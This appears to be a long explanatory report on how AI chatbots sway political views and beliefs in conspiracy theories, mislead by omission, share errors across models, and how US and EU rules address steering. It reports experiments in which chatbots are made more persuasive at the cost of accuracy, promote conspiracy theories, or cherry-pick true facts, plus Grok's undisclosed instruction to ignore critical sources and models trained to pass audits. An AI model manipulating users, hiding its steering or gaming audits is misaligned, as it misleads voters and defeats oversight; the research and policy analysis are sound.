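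According to Scientific American, the team ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland and found larger effects. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases. Americans may have been harder to move because most already had firm opinions about Trump. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also moved people by more than 10 points.

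Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger set of experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* the same month. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people's agreement with a statement by about 9 points out of 100, compared with a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of those conversations remained.

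The researchers then compared ways to make a model more persuasive. In one, they trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The table compares this with other changes.

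| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.6 | Higher, if post-training was the same |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, within the margin of error | +4.9 |
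| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Tailoring arguments to the user | +0.4 | Not reported |

OpenAI's later post-training of GPT-4o thus increased its persuasiveness by more than the gain expected from a tenfold increase in computing power. The Llama result also means that a group without much money could build a persuasive chatbot from open weights.

### More persuasive, less accurate

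The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate. When the researchers instructed the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

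Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed. The chatbots in these conditions made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

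The study found no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no detectable effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models that try to produce many supporting facts may run out of true ones. The fine-tuned Llama models became more accurate without becoming less persuasive, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between accuracy and persuasiveness.

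Another language model checked all 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. In the *Nature* experiments, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries, although the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to facts.

### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

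Support for a candidate is largely a matter of values. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs about facts in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
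|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Chatbots can substantially reduce false beliefs, but most of those tested were about as good at increasing them. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments of the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, lowering belief by 14 points.

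In the first experiment, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but someone who gets a misleading answer outside an experiment won't automatically get a correction a few minutes later.

After conversations that argued against a theory, the share of people who said they would publicly post in favour of it also fell, by 24 percentage points. Conversations that promoted a theory increased willingness to post in favour of it at most slightly, even when they raised belief.

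These ratings can change more than people's beliefs do. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how such conversations work, points out that the statement people rate often includes the evidence they gave for their theory. Someone may lower their rating because one piece of evidence was wrong and still think the theory is true.

### Misleading people with true statements

The result in the third row of the table is the closest to omission. GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, and fact-checking rated only about 6% of its claims for the theories as clearly false, but it still made people more likely to believe the theories. The restriction reduced the effect from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the model didn't really argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. When it did, it was about 64% as effective as without the restriction. Costello and colleagues suggest that it chose facts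 that seemed to support the theory and left out the context.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why this can work even on a sensible reader. The study concerns chatbots that select evidence to fit what the user already thinks, but the same calculation applies to any one-sided selection. For each new fact, a rational person should update as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this fact if the theory is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the theory is false)

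Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that rain alone destroyed the Orlin dam or that neglect contributed, so the odds are 1 to 1. A chatbot then gives them five true facts about the storm. If each fact is twice as likely to come up when rain alone was to blame, the odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, and the person is now 97% sure. But they wrongly treated the five facts as a fair sample. Someone who knew that Orlin Power had chosen the facts should barely change their mind, because the company would have found five such facts either way.

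In the study's experiment, 105 people worked on a number puzzle with an ordinary GPT model, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points. The puzzle was not political, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of political omission. A direct test would give two groups the same account of an event, except that one version would leave out an important fact, and then ask both groups who was responsible.

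### Warnings

Warning people in advance that a chatbot may be one-sided seems to make it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some read a short warning that people can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Without the warning, the chatbot moved people's views by about 8 points out of 100, and the warning cut this by roughly half. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for, in addition to the warning, made no clear difference.

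This doesn't necessarily contradict Fisher and colleagues' finding that noticing bias gave no protection. Their participants may have noticed the bias only after the conversation had influenced them, and those who noticed weren't a random group.

However, warnings about bias can also protect false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made this drop 28% smaller and led them to argue more. Politicians who call a chatbot biased may therefore make their supporters less likely to accept its accurate corrections as well as its misleading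 claims.

### From a study to an election

Suppose 40 out of 100 people would vote for a basic income of $1,500 a month after an unrelated conversation, and 61 would after a persuasive one. The effect is 21 percentage points, which is a relative increase of more than half. An average shift of 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale of support for a candidate doesn't show how many people would change their vote. If ten people each move from 20 to 23, probably none of them would, but if they each move from 49 to 52, all ten might.

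Suppose 100,000 people are voting on the basic income, and 2,000 of them discuss it with a chatbot. For 1,000 of those, the chatbot argues in favor, and the conversation raises their support by 21 percentage points. That adds 210 votes if they vote immediately. If they vote a month later and a third of the effect remains, it adds 70 votes, or 0.07% of the total. Even this is an overestimate, because some of the 1,000 would already have supported the proposal.

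This calculation depends most on how few conversations are about politics. On Velez and colleagues' app, about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the 2026 midterm elections, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. The people who do raise politics are probably the most interested in it, and such people are usually harder to persuade.

People also see sources with competing views between a conversation and an election, and they can stop using a chatbot that seems to push a view. Users who had received the hidden arguments rated the app as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They used it about as much as the other users during the trial, but the researchers were paying them to use it.

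The effects could be larger in ordinary life than in these studies. The researchers deliberately kept the hidden instructions restrained, and they neither fine-tuned the chatbot to persuade nor gave it slanted search sources. Nature Asia notes that participants in the *Nature* experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Such a warning can weaken the effect.

Timing also matters because people ask about politics more often on Election Day, and the effect of an answer then has hardly any time to fade before they vote. If 20,000 of the 100,000 voters in the example asked a chatbot that day, and half of them used the slanted one, the same 21-point effect would produce 2,100 extra votes, enough to decide a close contest.

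## What happens to shared public knowledge?

A slanted answer may affect what a society knows in common even if it barely changes any one person's mind. Shared public knowledge means facts that people of different political views can all find and expect each other to know. That expectation matters because people often act on what they think others know. Someone living below the Orlin dam who learns about the postponed repair can complain alone to the owner, but will probably join a protest only if the neighbours seem to know too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* similarly argues that authoritarian governments have more to fear from information that shows citizens what other citizens know.

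Chatbots altered by fine-tuning or content filtering could damage shared public knowledge in four ways. Many products may use the same model and repeat its omissions. Different groups may get different facts. People and software may copy altered answers into web pages, encyclopedias and later training data. Users also can't see what an answer left out.

The damage depends on how many people rely on chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source. According to Press Gazette, this use isn't rising in Britain or the United States. It is also highest among people who are very interested in news, and they probably have many other sources. But the survey covers only the use of standalone chatbots for news, and people also get political facts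 from AI summaries in search engines and from chatbots they use for homework.

### One model behind many products

Suppose each of three chatbots has a 30% chance of leaving out the dam's postponed repair. If their omissions are independent, someone who asks all three will miss the fact 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three run on the same model and always omit the same facts, that person will miss it 30% of the time. The middle row of the table assumes that their omissions are shared half of the time and independent the other half.

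| Omissions | One chatbot omits the fact | Two both omit it | All three omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| Half shared | 30% | 19.5% | 16.4% |
| Fully shared | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An audit that tested each chatbot separately would produce only the first column of figures and miss the difference. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising it in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring method can seem best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off, because they all make the same mistakes.

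Open-weight models make this kind of sharing easy. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters built its Thomson-1 model on a system adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, and that the legal technology company Harvey built its Tenet model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. In February, 69% of the new fine-tuned or adapted versions they tracked were built on Qwen.

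Alibaba's own count is much higher, at more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, while the model-sharing site Hugging Face counts 151,448 in a report that Constellation Research quotes.

Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use a model. Automated tests may download the same small model repeatedly, while a company can serve millions of people from one download. theCUBE Research reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters, much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, account for 83% of all-time downloads where the size is known. American businesses still mostly buy from American developers. In spending data that Nolan cites, Anthropic had a 43.5% share in July 2026 and OpenAI had 39.7%, while 6.1% of businesses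 that bought AI paid for platforms offering open-weight models.

These figures don't measure how many products keep a Chinese model's political restrictions, or how often people ask those products about politics. Lawyers who use a model to review contracts, for example, rarely need to ask it about Tiananmen. Distillation passes on censorship only in some cases. The R1-based Llama inherited it, but the finance model Albergotti described did not.

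### Do separate models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies aren't fully independent, because their developers use much of the same web text and similar training methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

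Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which 20 employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the employers had ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement wasn't necessarily a mistake.

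*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This result needs similar caution. Even independent forecasters would have correlated errors, because nearly all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much measured agreement between models depends on the comparison. When the researchers allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would look like a hard question. The choice of models also mattered, as OpenAI's models looked unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, and the correlation appeared only once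 they added other companies' models. Omissions raise the same problem, because every chatbot might leave out a fact through a shared blind spot or because the fact is unimportant.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured variety directly. They had 27 models write about 155 topics, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated

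D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each group's share of the claims. D is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Four equally common claims give a D of 4, but if one of them makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, D is only about 1.2.

GPT-5 had the highest average variety score of any model, at 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 18.7% higher, at 3,110. Variety has grown over the past three years in every model family tested except Qwen, and giving models search results increased it further. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the models' English answers reflected the English Wikipedia's account significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia's.

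These results suggest that people who replace search with a chatbot will come across a narrower range of claims, although few people read 40 search results. A false claim also adds as much to D as a true one, so more variety doesn't mean more accuracy. All the topics had reasonably full Wikipedia articles, so the study can't show what happens with obscure events, where omissions are probably more common.

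### Different facts for different groups

People in different countries already use different chatbots. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but finds little use in Europe or North America. It also estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing products, and the shares for Belarus and Cuba represent relatively few people because AI use there is low. People in Minsk and Warsaw who ask a chatbot about Taiwan may well get different accounts. People who ask the same model in different languages may too, as CAISI found with Kimi K2 Thinking.

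Within a country, people might choose sources that suit their politics. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes the idea of giving an encyclopedia separate "pro-life" and "pro-choice" entries on abortion. Readers of the two entries could then learn different facts about the subject. The Reuters Institute found that people on the far left and far right are more likely than average to use chatbots for news (16% and 15% do so weekly), but this doesn't show that the two groups use different chatbots.

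There is no evidence yet on whether people who use different chatbots end up knowing different things. Belarusians and Poles already had very different news media before DeepSeek existed, so comparing what they know today wouldn't show whether chatbots caused any differences. Researchers would need to ask both groups the same factual questions before and after they started using chatbots.

### Grokipedia and copied answers

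On October 27, 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with 885,279 entries. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that the chatbot Grok writes the articles and chooses their sources, while readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text. A slant in Grok can therefore end up in a reference article that looks independent of the chatbot.

*What did Elon change?* (2025), by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, compares Grokipedia's sources with those of the English Wikipedia. Among articles without a licence notice crediting Wikipedia, Grokipedia's versions were 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors call "generally unreliable". This measure favours Wikipedia because it uses Wikipedia's own standard of reliability. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times,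 while Wikipedia cited neither, though these are tiny shares of Grokipedia's citations. Grokipedia also cited more academic and government sources than Wikipedia did.

Grokipedia copies some articles from Wikipedia and drops the references. PolitiFact reports that its article about Monday was a 96% match for Wikipedia's but had none of Wikipedia's 22 references, which makes the claims harder to check.

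Other chatbots now cite Grokipedia. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that the analytics company Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2%. ChatGPT cited the English Wikipedia about 11 times as often. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* adds that many of these citations appear in answers to niche questions, and that ChatGPT often lists Grokipedia among its first sources. Grokipedia may therefore be filling data voids, as the Pravda network did.

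A mistake by Grok could enter Grokipedia, then a ChatGPT answer, then a blog post that another developer collects as training text. If three chatbots give the same answer, they might all be repeating one article. The first two steps are possible today, although the citation counts don't show how many false claims have reached ChatGPT this way. The last step, from blog post to training text to another model's answers, is also plausible because state media in training data can shift a model's answers, but there is no direct evidence that this has happened with Grokipedia.

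LSE Impact Blog's *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) notes that Grok was probably trained on Wikipedia, and that some people edit Wikipedia with AI tools, though its regular editors mostly resist them. Wright and colleagues warn that if AI-generated text fills the pages that chatbots search, those searches may stop adding variety to the chatbots' answers.

### Omissions and friction

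Researchers can sometimes find and count the posts that a social media platform deletes. As *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out, only the user who gets a language model's refusal sees it. If the model answers but omits information, even that user may not notice.

Many people who use chatbots for news don't check the sources. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents said they use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to the original sources. That is a little under half of the users, and the real share may be lower because people tend to exaggerate good habits in surveys.

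The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the study of Chinese encyclopedias, says censorship works partly through friction. Making information slower, more expensive or more awkward to get deters many people, even if determined ones can still get it. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot why the Orlin dam collapsed. If the answer mentions the postponed repair, nearly all of them learn about it. If the answer leaves it out and 5% look further, only 500 learn about it. The inquiry's report is still on a public website, but those 500 can no longer expect their neighbours to know what it found.

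Default settings can also make switching to another chatbot less convenient. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Some of those countries also restrict American services, so the default may not be the main reason for DeepSeek's popularity.

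Roberts studied Chinese internet censorship rather than chatbots. Opening a second chatbot usually takes less effort than getting around China's Great Firewall, so friction may be weaker for chatbot users. But a fluent, incomplete answer gives readers no reason to look for more, unlike a blocked page, which often lets them guess that something is missing.

### How chatbots could spread suppressed facts

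Newspapers and broadcasters also leave things out, so chatbots should be compared with what people would read or watch without them. Competition between developers helps because a user can put the same question to three chatbots in a minute, which is much easier than comparing three newspapers. If Grok and ChatGPT disagree about an event, the user at least knows to check. Comparing answers is better for catching false statements than omissions, especially omissions that all three chatbots share, and it helps only the people who do it.

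Chatbots could help most where the local press is censored, even if they omit some facts themselves. Suppose a newspaper leaves out 90% of the facts that embarrass its government, and a foreign chatbot leaves out 30%. Someone who reads the newspaper and also learns every fact the chatbot provides would miss at most 30%.

People seem to use chatbots this way. In a Reuters Institute survey, about a third of those who get news from chatbots ask them how reliable a news source is, and a similar share use them to translate news. Checking reliability ranks high among uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, which both score low on press freedom. The survey doesn't show whether the answers are good. Chatbots tend to flatter governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom, so people who can ask in English may get a less flattering account.

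Many of the people who would benefit most can't use the leading American chatbots. Microsoft found that DeepSeek's adoption was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology. An open-weight model might be more useful there because blocking a website doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. It might be especially useful if someone has retrained it to answer censored questions.

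## Who may steer the answers, and what must they disclose?

Chinese law lists the political content that companies' chatbots must avoid. The United States and the European Union have no comparable list and mostly let companies decide what their chatbots answer. But both have begun to regulate how companies shape those answers and what they tell people about it.

### Rules for models the US government buys

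*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed on July 23, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

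The order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and lists concepts such as systemic racism under it. All its examples of bias are left-leaning, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The order mainly targets deliberate choices, so it is unclear whether a model would break the rule if it leaned left only because its training documents did.

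Companies can meet the neutrality requirement partly through disclosure. The order directed the White House budget office to accept system prompts, specifications or test results as evidence, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If a company breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, it must pay for its model's removal. The budget office's December 2025 guidance, memorandum M-26-04, directs agencies to obtain documents such as a model card (a summary of how a model works and performed in tests) and to give users a way to report bad answers.

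In June 2026 the government proposed a standard contract clause based on the two principles. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a submission from a technology policy think tank, quotes the clause's main text. The quoted passage no longer mentions DEI, but also lacks the exception for judgments that users can see.

These rules cover only government purchases, and the July order states that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold to the public. A second order, in December 2025, went beyond purchasing and directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how federal law applies when a state requires companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs".

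### The FTC's theory of deception

The Commission responded on July 1, 2026, with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices.

As the law firm Spencer Fane explains the theory, companies advertise their models as tools that give the best answer available, so customers expect accurate answers that serve their own goals, within the limits of the technology. If a developer secretly steers the answers towards some other goal, customers don't get what they were led to expect. Had they known, they might have paid less or chosen another product, so the steering is probably deceptive. Unlike in an unfairness case, the Commission wouldn't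 have to weigh the harm against any benefits.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot as "the most accurate guide to America's dams", and Orlin Power secretly pays it to blame the collapse only on rain. A customer then uses the chatbot to decide whether to buy a house below another of Orlin's dams. Under the FTC's theory, the company has deceived that customer even if every sentence about the rain is true. The theory wouldn't apply if the chatbot had got the cause wrong by accident, because it covers deliberate design choices, not ordinary hallucinations (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026). The company could avoid the deception by disclosing clearly and prominently that Orlin Power influences the answers.

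The evidence for what customers expect is weak. The proposal claims that over 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. According to Szóka and colleagues, this figure comes from an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of users checked facts during their conversations with Claude. The other users may have been busy or not very interested, and some may have checked elsewhere. A survey asking people whether they expect chatbots to be politically neutral would be better evidence.

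### State laws and the statement's legal force

The FTC also argues that obeying a state law does not excuse deceiving customers, and that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with Section 5. Its example is Colorado's AI law, which, according to the FTC's announcement (2026), appears to coerce companies into advancing the state's "ideological objectives".

The revised Colorado law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it has little to do with how a chatbot describes an election or a massacre. It requires documentation from developers and notices to the people affected. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that these requirements do not force a company to deceive anyone. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create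 Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, also rejects the assumption that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate.

On August 31, 2026, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's statement as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, and the law firm BCLP calls a policy statement the agency's least binding tool. The three advocacy groups compare it with the Federal Communications Commission's 2005 policy statement on internet access. The FCC tried to enforce the principles in that statement against the cable company Comcast, but a court threw out the order in 2010. However, an FTC investigation is expensive, so a company might change its model to avoid one even if it expected to win in court.

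### Can the government judge accuracy?

Objections came from groups that often disagree, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Most published criticism is about free speech. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the government may not correct what it sees as bias in private speech. Szóka and colleagues argue that this still applies when the government calls the correction "consumer protection", because the FTC can't enforce a promise of accuracy without deciding what is accurate.

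In 2004 activists asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman declined because the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself. Courts also tend to treat vague boasts as "puffery", meaning claims that customers don't take literally. In 2020, for example, a court dismissed a claim by PragerU, a conservative media organisation, that YouTube had broken its promises about free expression. Grok's description as "truth-seeking" is probably also too vague to enforce.

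The three groups add that the government can be wrong about facts. The White House has accused a former official of "baselessly" denying that the 2020 election was rigged, although Joe Biden won it. A model that repeated the official account would be inaccurate, and a future administration could use the same power to enforce its own views on climate or vaccines.

The standard is also vague. The FTC concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". A disclaimer might not solve this, because the company would have to guess how prominent to make it. The company would also have to describe its own values as conflicting with accuracy, which the critics consider unconstitutional compelled speech.

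The free-market R Street Institute takes a position between the two sides. Its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees that a patchwork of state laws is a problem, since more than 1,800 AI bills are pending, mostly in the states. It wants the FTC to deal narrowly with states that obstruct interstate commerce and to stay out of "algorithmic speech policing."

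There is a reasonable case for part of the proposal. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, calls it a genuine consumer protection concern when people rely on a system for important decisions without knowing that it pursues unexpected goals. Sayyed supports several elements that follow established law and objects to others that depart from it. TechFreedom replies that customers can compare chatbots themselves. But comparison works poorly when customers don't notice the steering, and most participants in the experiment with opinionated writing assistants didn't notice it.

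The case is strongest when a company makes a specific promise that someone can check without judging any political answer. The FTC has acted against a company that overstated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text, and against another that claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer. Similarly, if a company promised to publish every system prompt but kept one secret, the agency could prove the breach from the company's records without deciding whether the secret prompt made the answers better or worse.

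### Would the theory apply to both sides?

As written, the theory could apply to steering in any direction. The draft calls a company's motives "irrelevant", whether it wants to make a profit or shape public opinion, and Inside Privacy (2026) notes that it covers undisclosed objectives besides ideological ones. But its political examples all involve steering in the same direction, such as a developer who corrects supposed "historical injustices" in the facts or one who puts "so-called 'equity'" before accuracy.

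Grok would be an obvious test of disclosure rules. In February 2025 it had an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. xAI hadn't told users about this instruction, which is hard to reconcile with describing Grok as "truth-seeking". The "politically incorrect" instruction of July 2025 would make a weaker case because xAI had published it.

The three groups report that neither the FTC nor the rest of the administration has taken action against xAI over the steering of Grok, and that the Defense Department awarded the company a $200 million contract shortly after the "MechaHitler" posts. By contrast, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The Anthropic dispute also involved military use of Claude, so the two cases aren't a clean comparison of how the government treats political bias, but the dispute does give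 companies a reason to worry about more than the wording of the rule.

The theory would miss several kinds of slant that a company doesn't intend, whatever their direction. A model can pick up a political lean from its training texts without anyone intending it, and a business that builds on a Chinese open-weight model may pass on restrictions it doesn't know about. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) agrees that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue but argues that the FTC overlooks an important source of the problem by concentrating on what AI companies do intentionally. A chatbot can repeat a false story from the Pravda network, for example, even if its developer hasn't steered its answers.

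### What European law requires

For general chatbots, the EU's AI Act mostly requires disclosure and risk management. It doesn't require political neutrality or set a standard of accuracy for answers about politics. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they built them, give information to businesses that use them, and publish a summary of the training content. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. People must also be told when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

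The training summary includes the web domains that supplied the most text. This might reveal heavy use of a state news site, but it would not show most copied propaganda, which Waight and colleagues found mainly on other sites. A list of what went into the training data also doesn't show which lawful subjects the developer filtered out.

Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties names four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A hidden campaign to change millions of people's beliefs could count as manipulation, but a chatbot leaving one embarrassing fact out of its answers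 probably wouldn't.

The Digital Services Act, a separate law, addresses politics more directly by requiring the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate, and to pay for independent audits every year. X is one of these platforms, so the duties can cover Grok's replies there. A standalone chatbot has these duties only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

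The FTC would judge after the fact whether a company had misled its customers, while the EU asks for documents and risk assessments in advance. The European approach depends less on officials deciding which political answers are true. But much of the documentation goes only to regulators and business customers, so the reader of an altered answer may learn nothing from this approach.

### What disclosure and audits would catch

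Four practical remedies would help with different methods of steering.

| Remedy | What it would expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | Standing instructions, such as Grok's "politically incorrect" line | Filtered training texts, fine-tuning, search rankings, filters |
| Notices on limited answers | Known blocks, and facts removed for legal or policy reasons | Gaps and slants that the company hasn't noticed or won't admit |
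| Reports of government requests | Formal demands to block or change answers | Informal pressure, self-censorship, state media in training texts |
| Outside audits in several languages | Refusals, omissions and slant on the tested subjects, whatever the cause | Untested subjects, brief changes and, usually, who was responsible |

System prompts are the easiest thing to require companies to disclose. The text already exists, so a company wouldn't have to describe its own ideology, and the three groups think such a rule might survive a free-speech challenge. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some form of prompt disclosure. But a published prompt may be out of date or, like Grok's, incomplete. A requirement to keep a dated archive of every version, open to inspection by an outside auditor, would be harder to evade.

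Notices should come from the company's software, not the model, because the Oversight Board found models justifying refusals with rules they didn't apply to other leaders. A useful notice would be specific, such as "A court order prevents this service from naming the dam's owner," so that readers know what is missing and where to direct a complaint. People would soon ignore a permanent warning that answers "may be incomplete," since they would learn almost nothing from it.

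Reports of government requests would help separate legal orders from a company's own caution. If a developer received no request about Thailand but its model still refused to criticise the Thai king, the refusal would more likely come from the model's training. A report of zero requests wouldn't prove the absence of pressure, though. Officials can phone an executive or threaten an investigation, and Chinese developers have good reason to block more than the regulator asks for. Companies would need to log informal contacts too, and some governments would forbid them to publish the log.

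Of the four, only audits could detect every method of steering, because auditors examine the answers themselves. Audits need to cover several languages, since an English-only audit would have missed most of the party talking points that CAISI found in Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese answers. Auditors should also keep some questions secret, or a developer could train the model to pass.

Audits can also miss temporary changes. If an operator alters a system prompt for nine days in a 90-day quarter, an audit on one random day has a 10% chance of catching the change. Audits on ten random days have about a two-in-three chance, assuming each would detect the change if it was in effect. To find the cause of a changed answer, auditors would also need access to the base model, the fine-tuned model without its filters, and the prompt in use that day. Companies rarely give this access.
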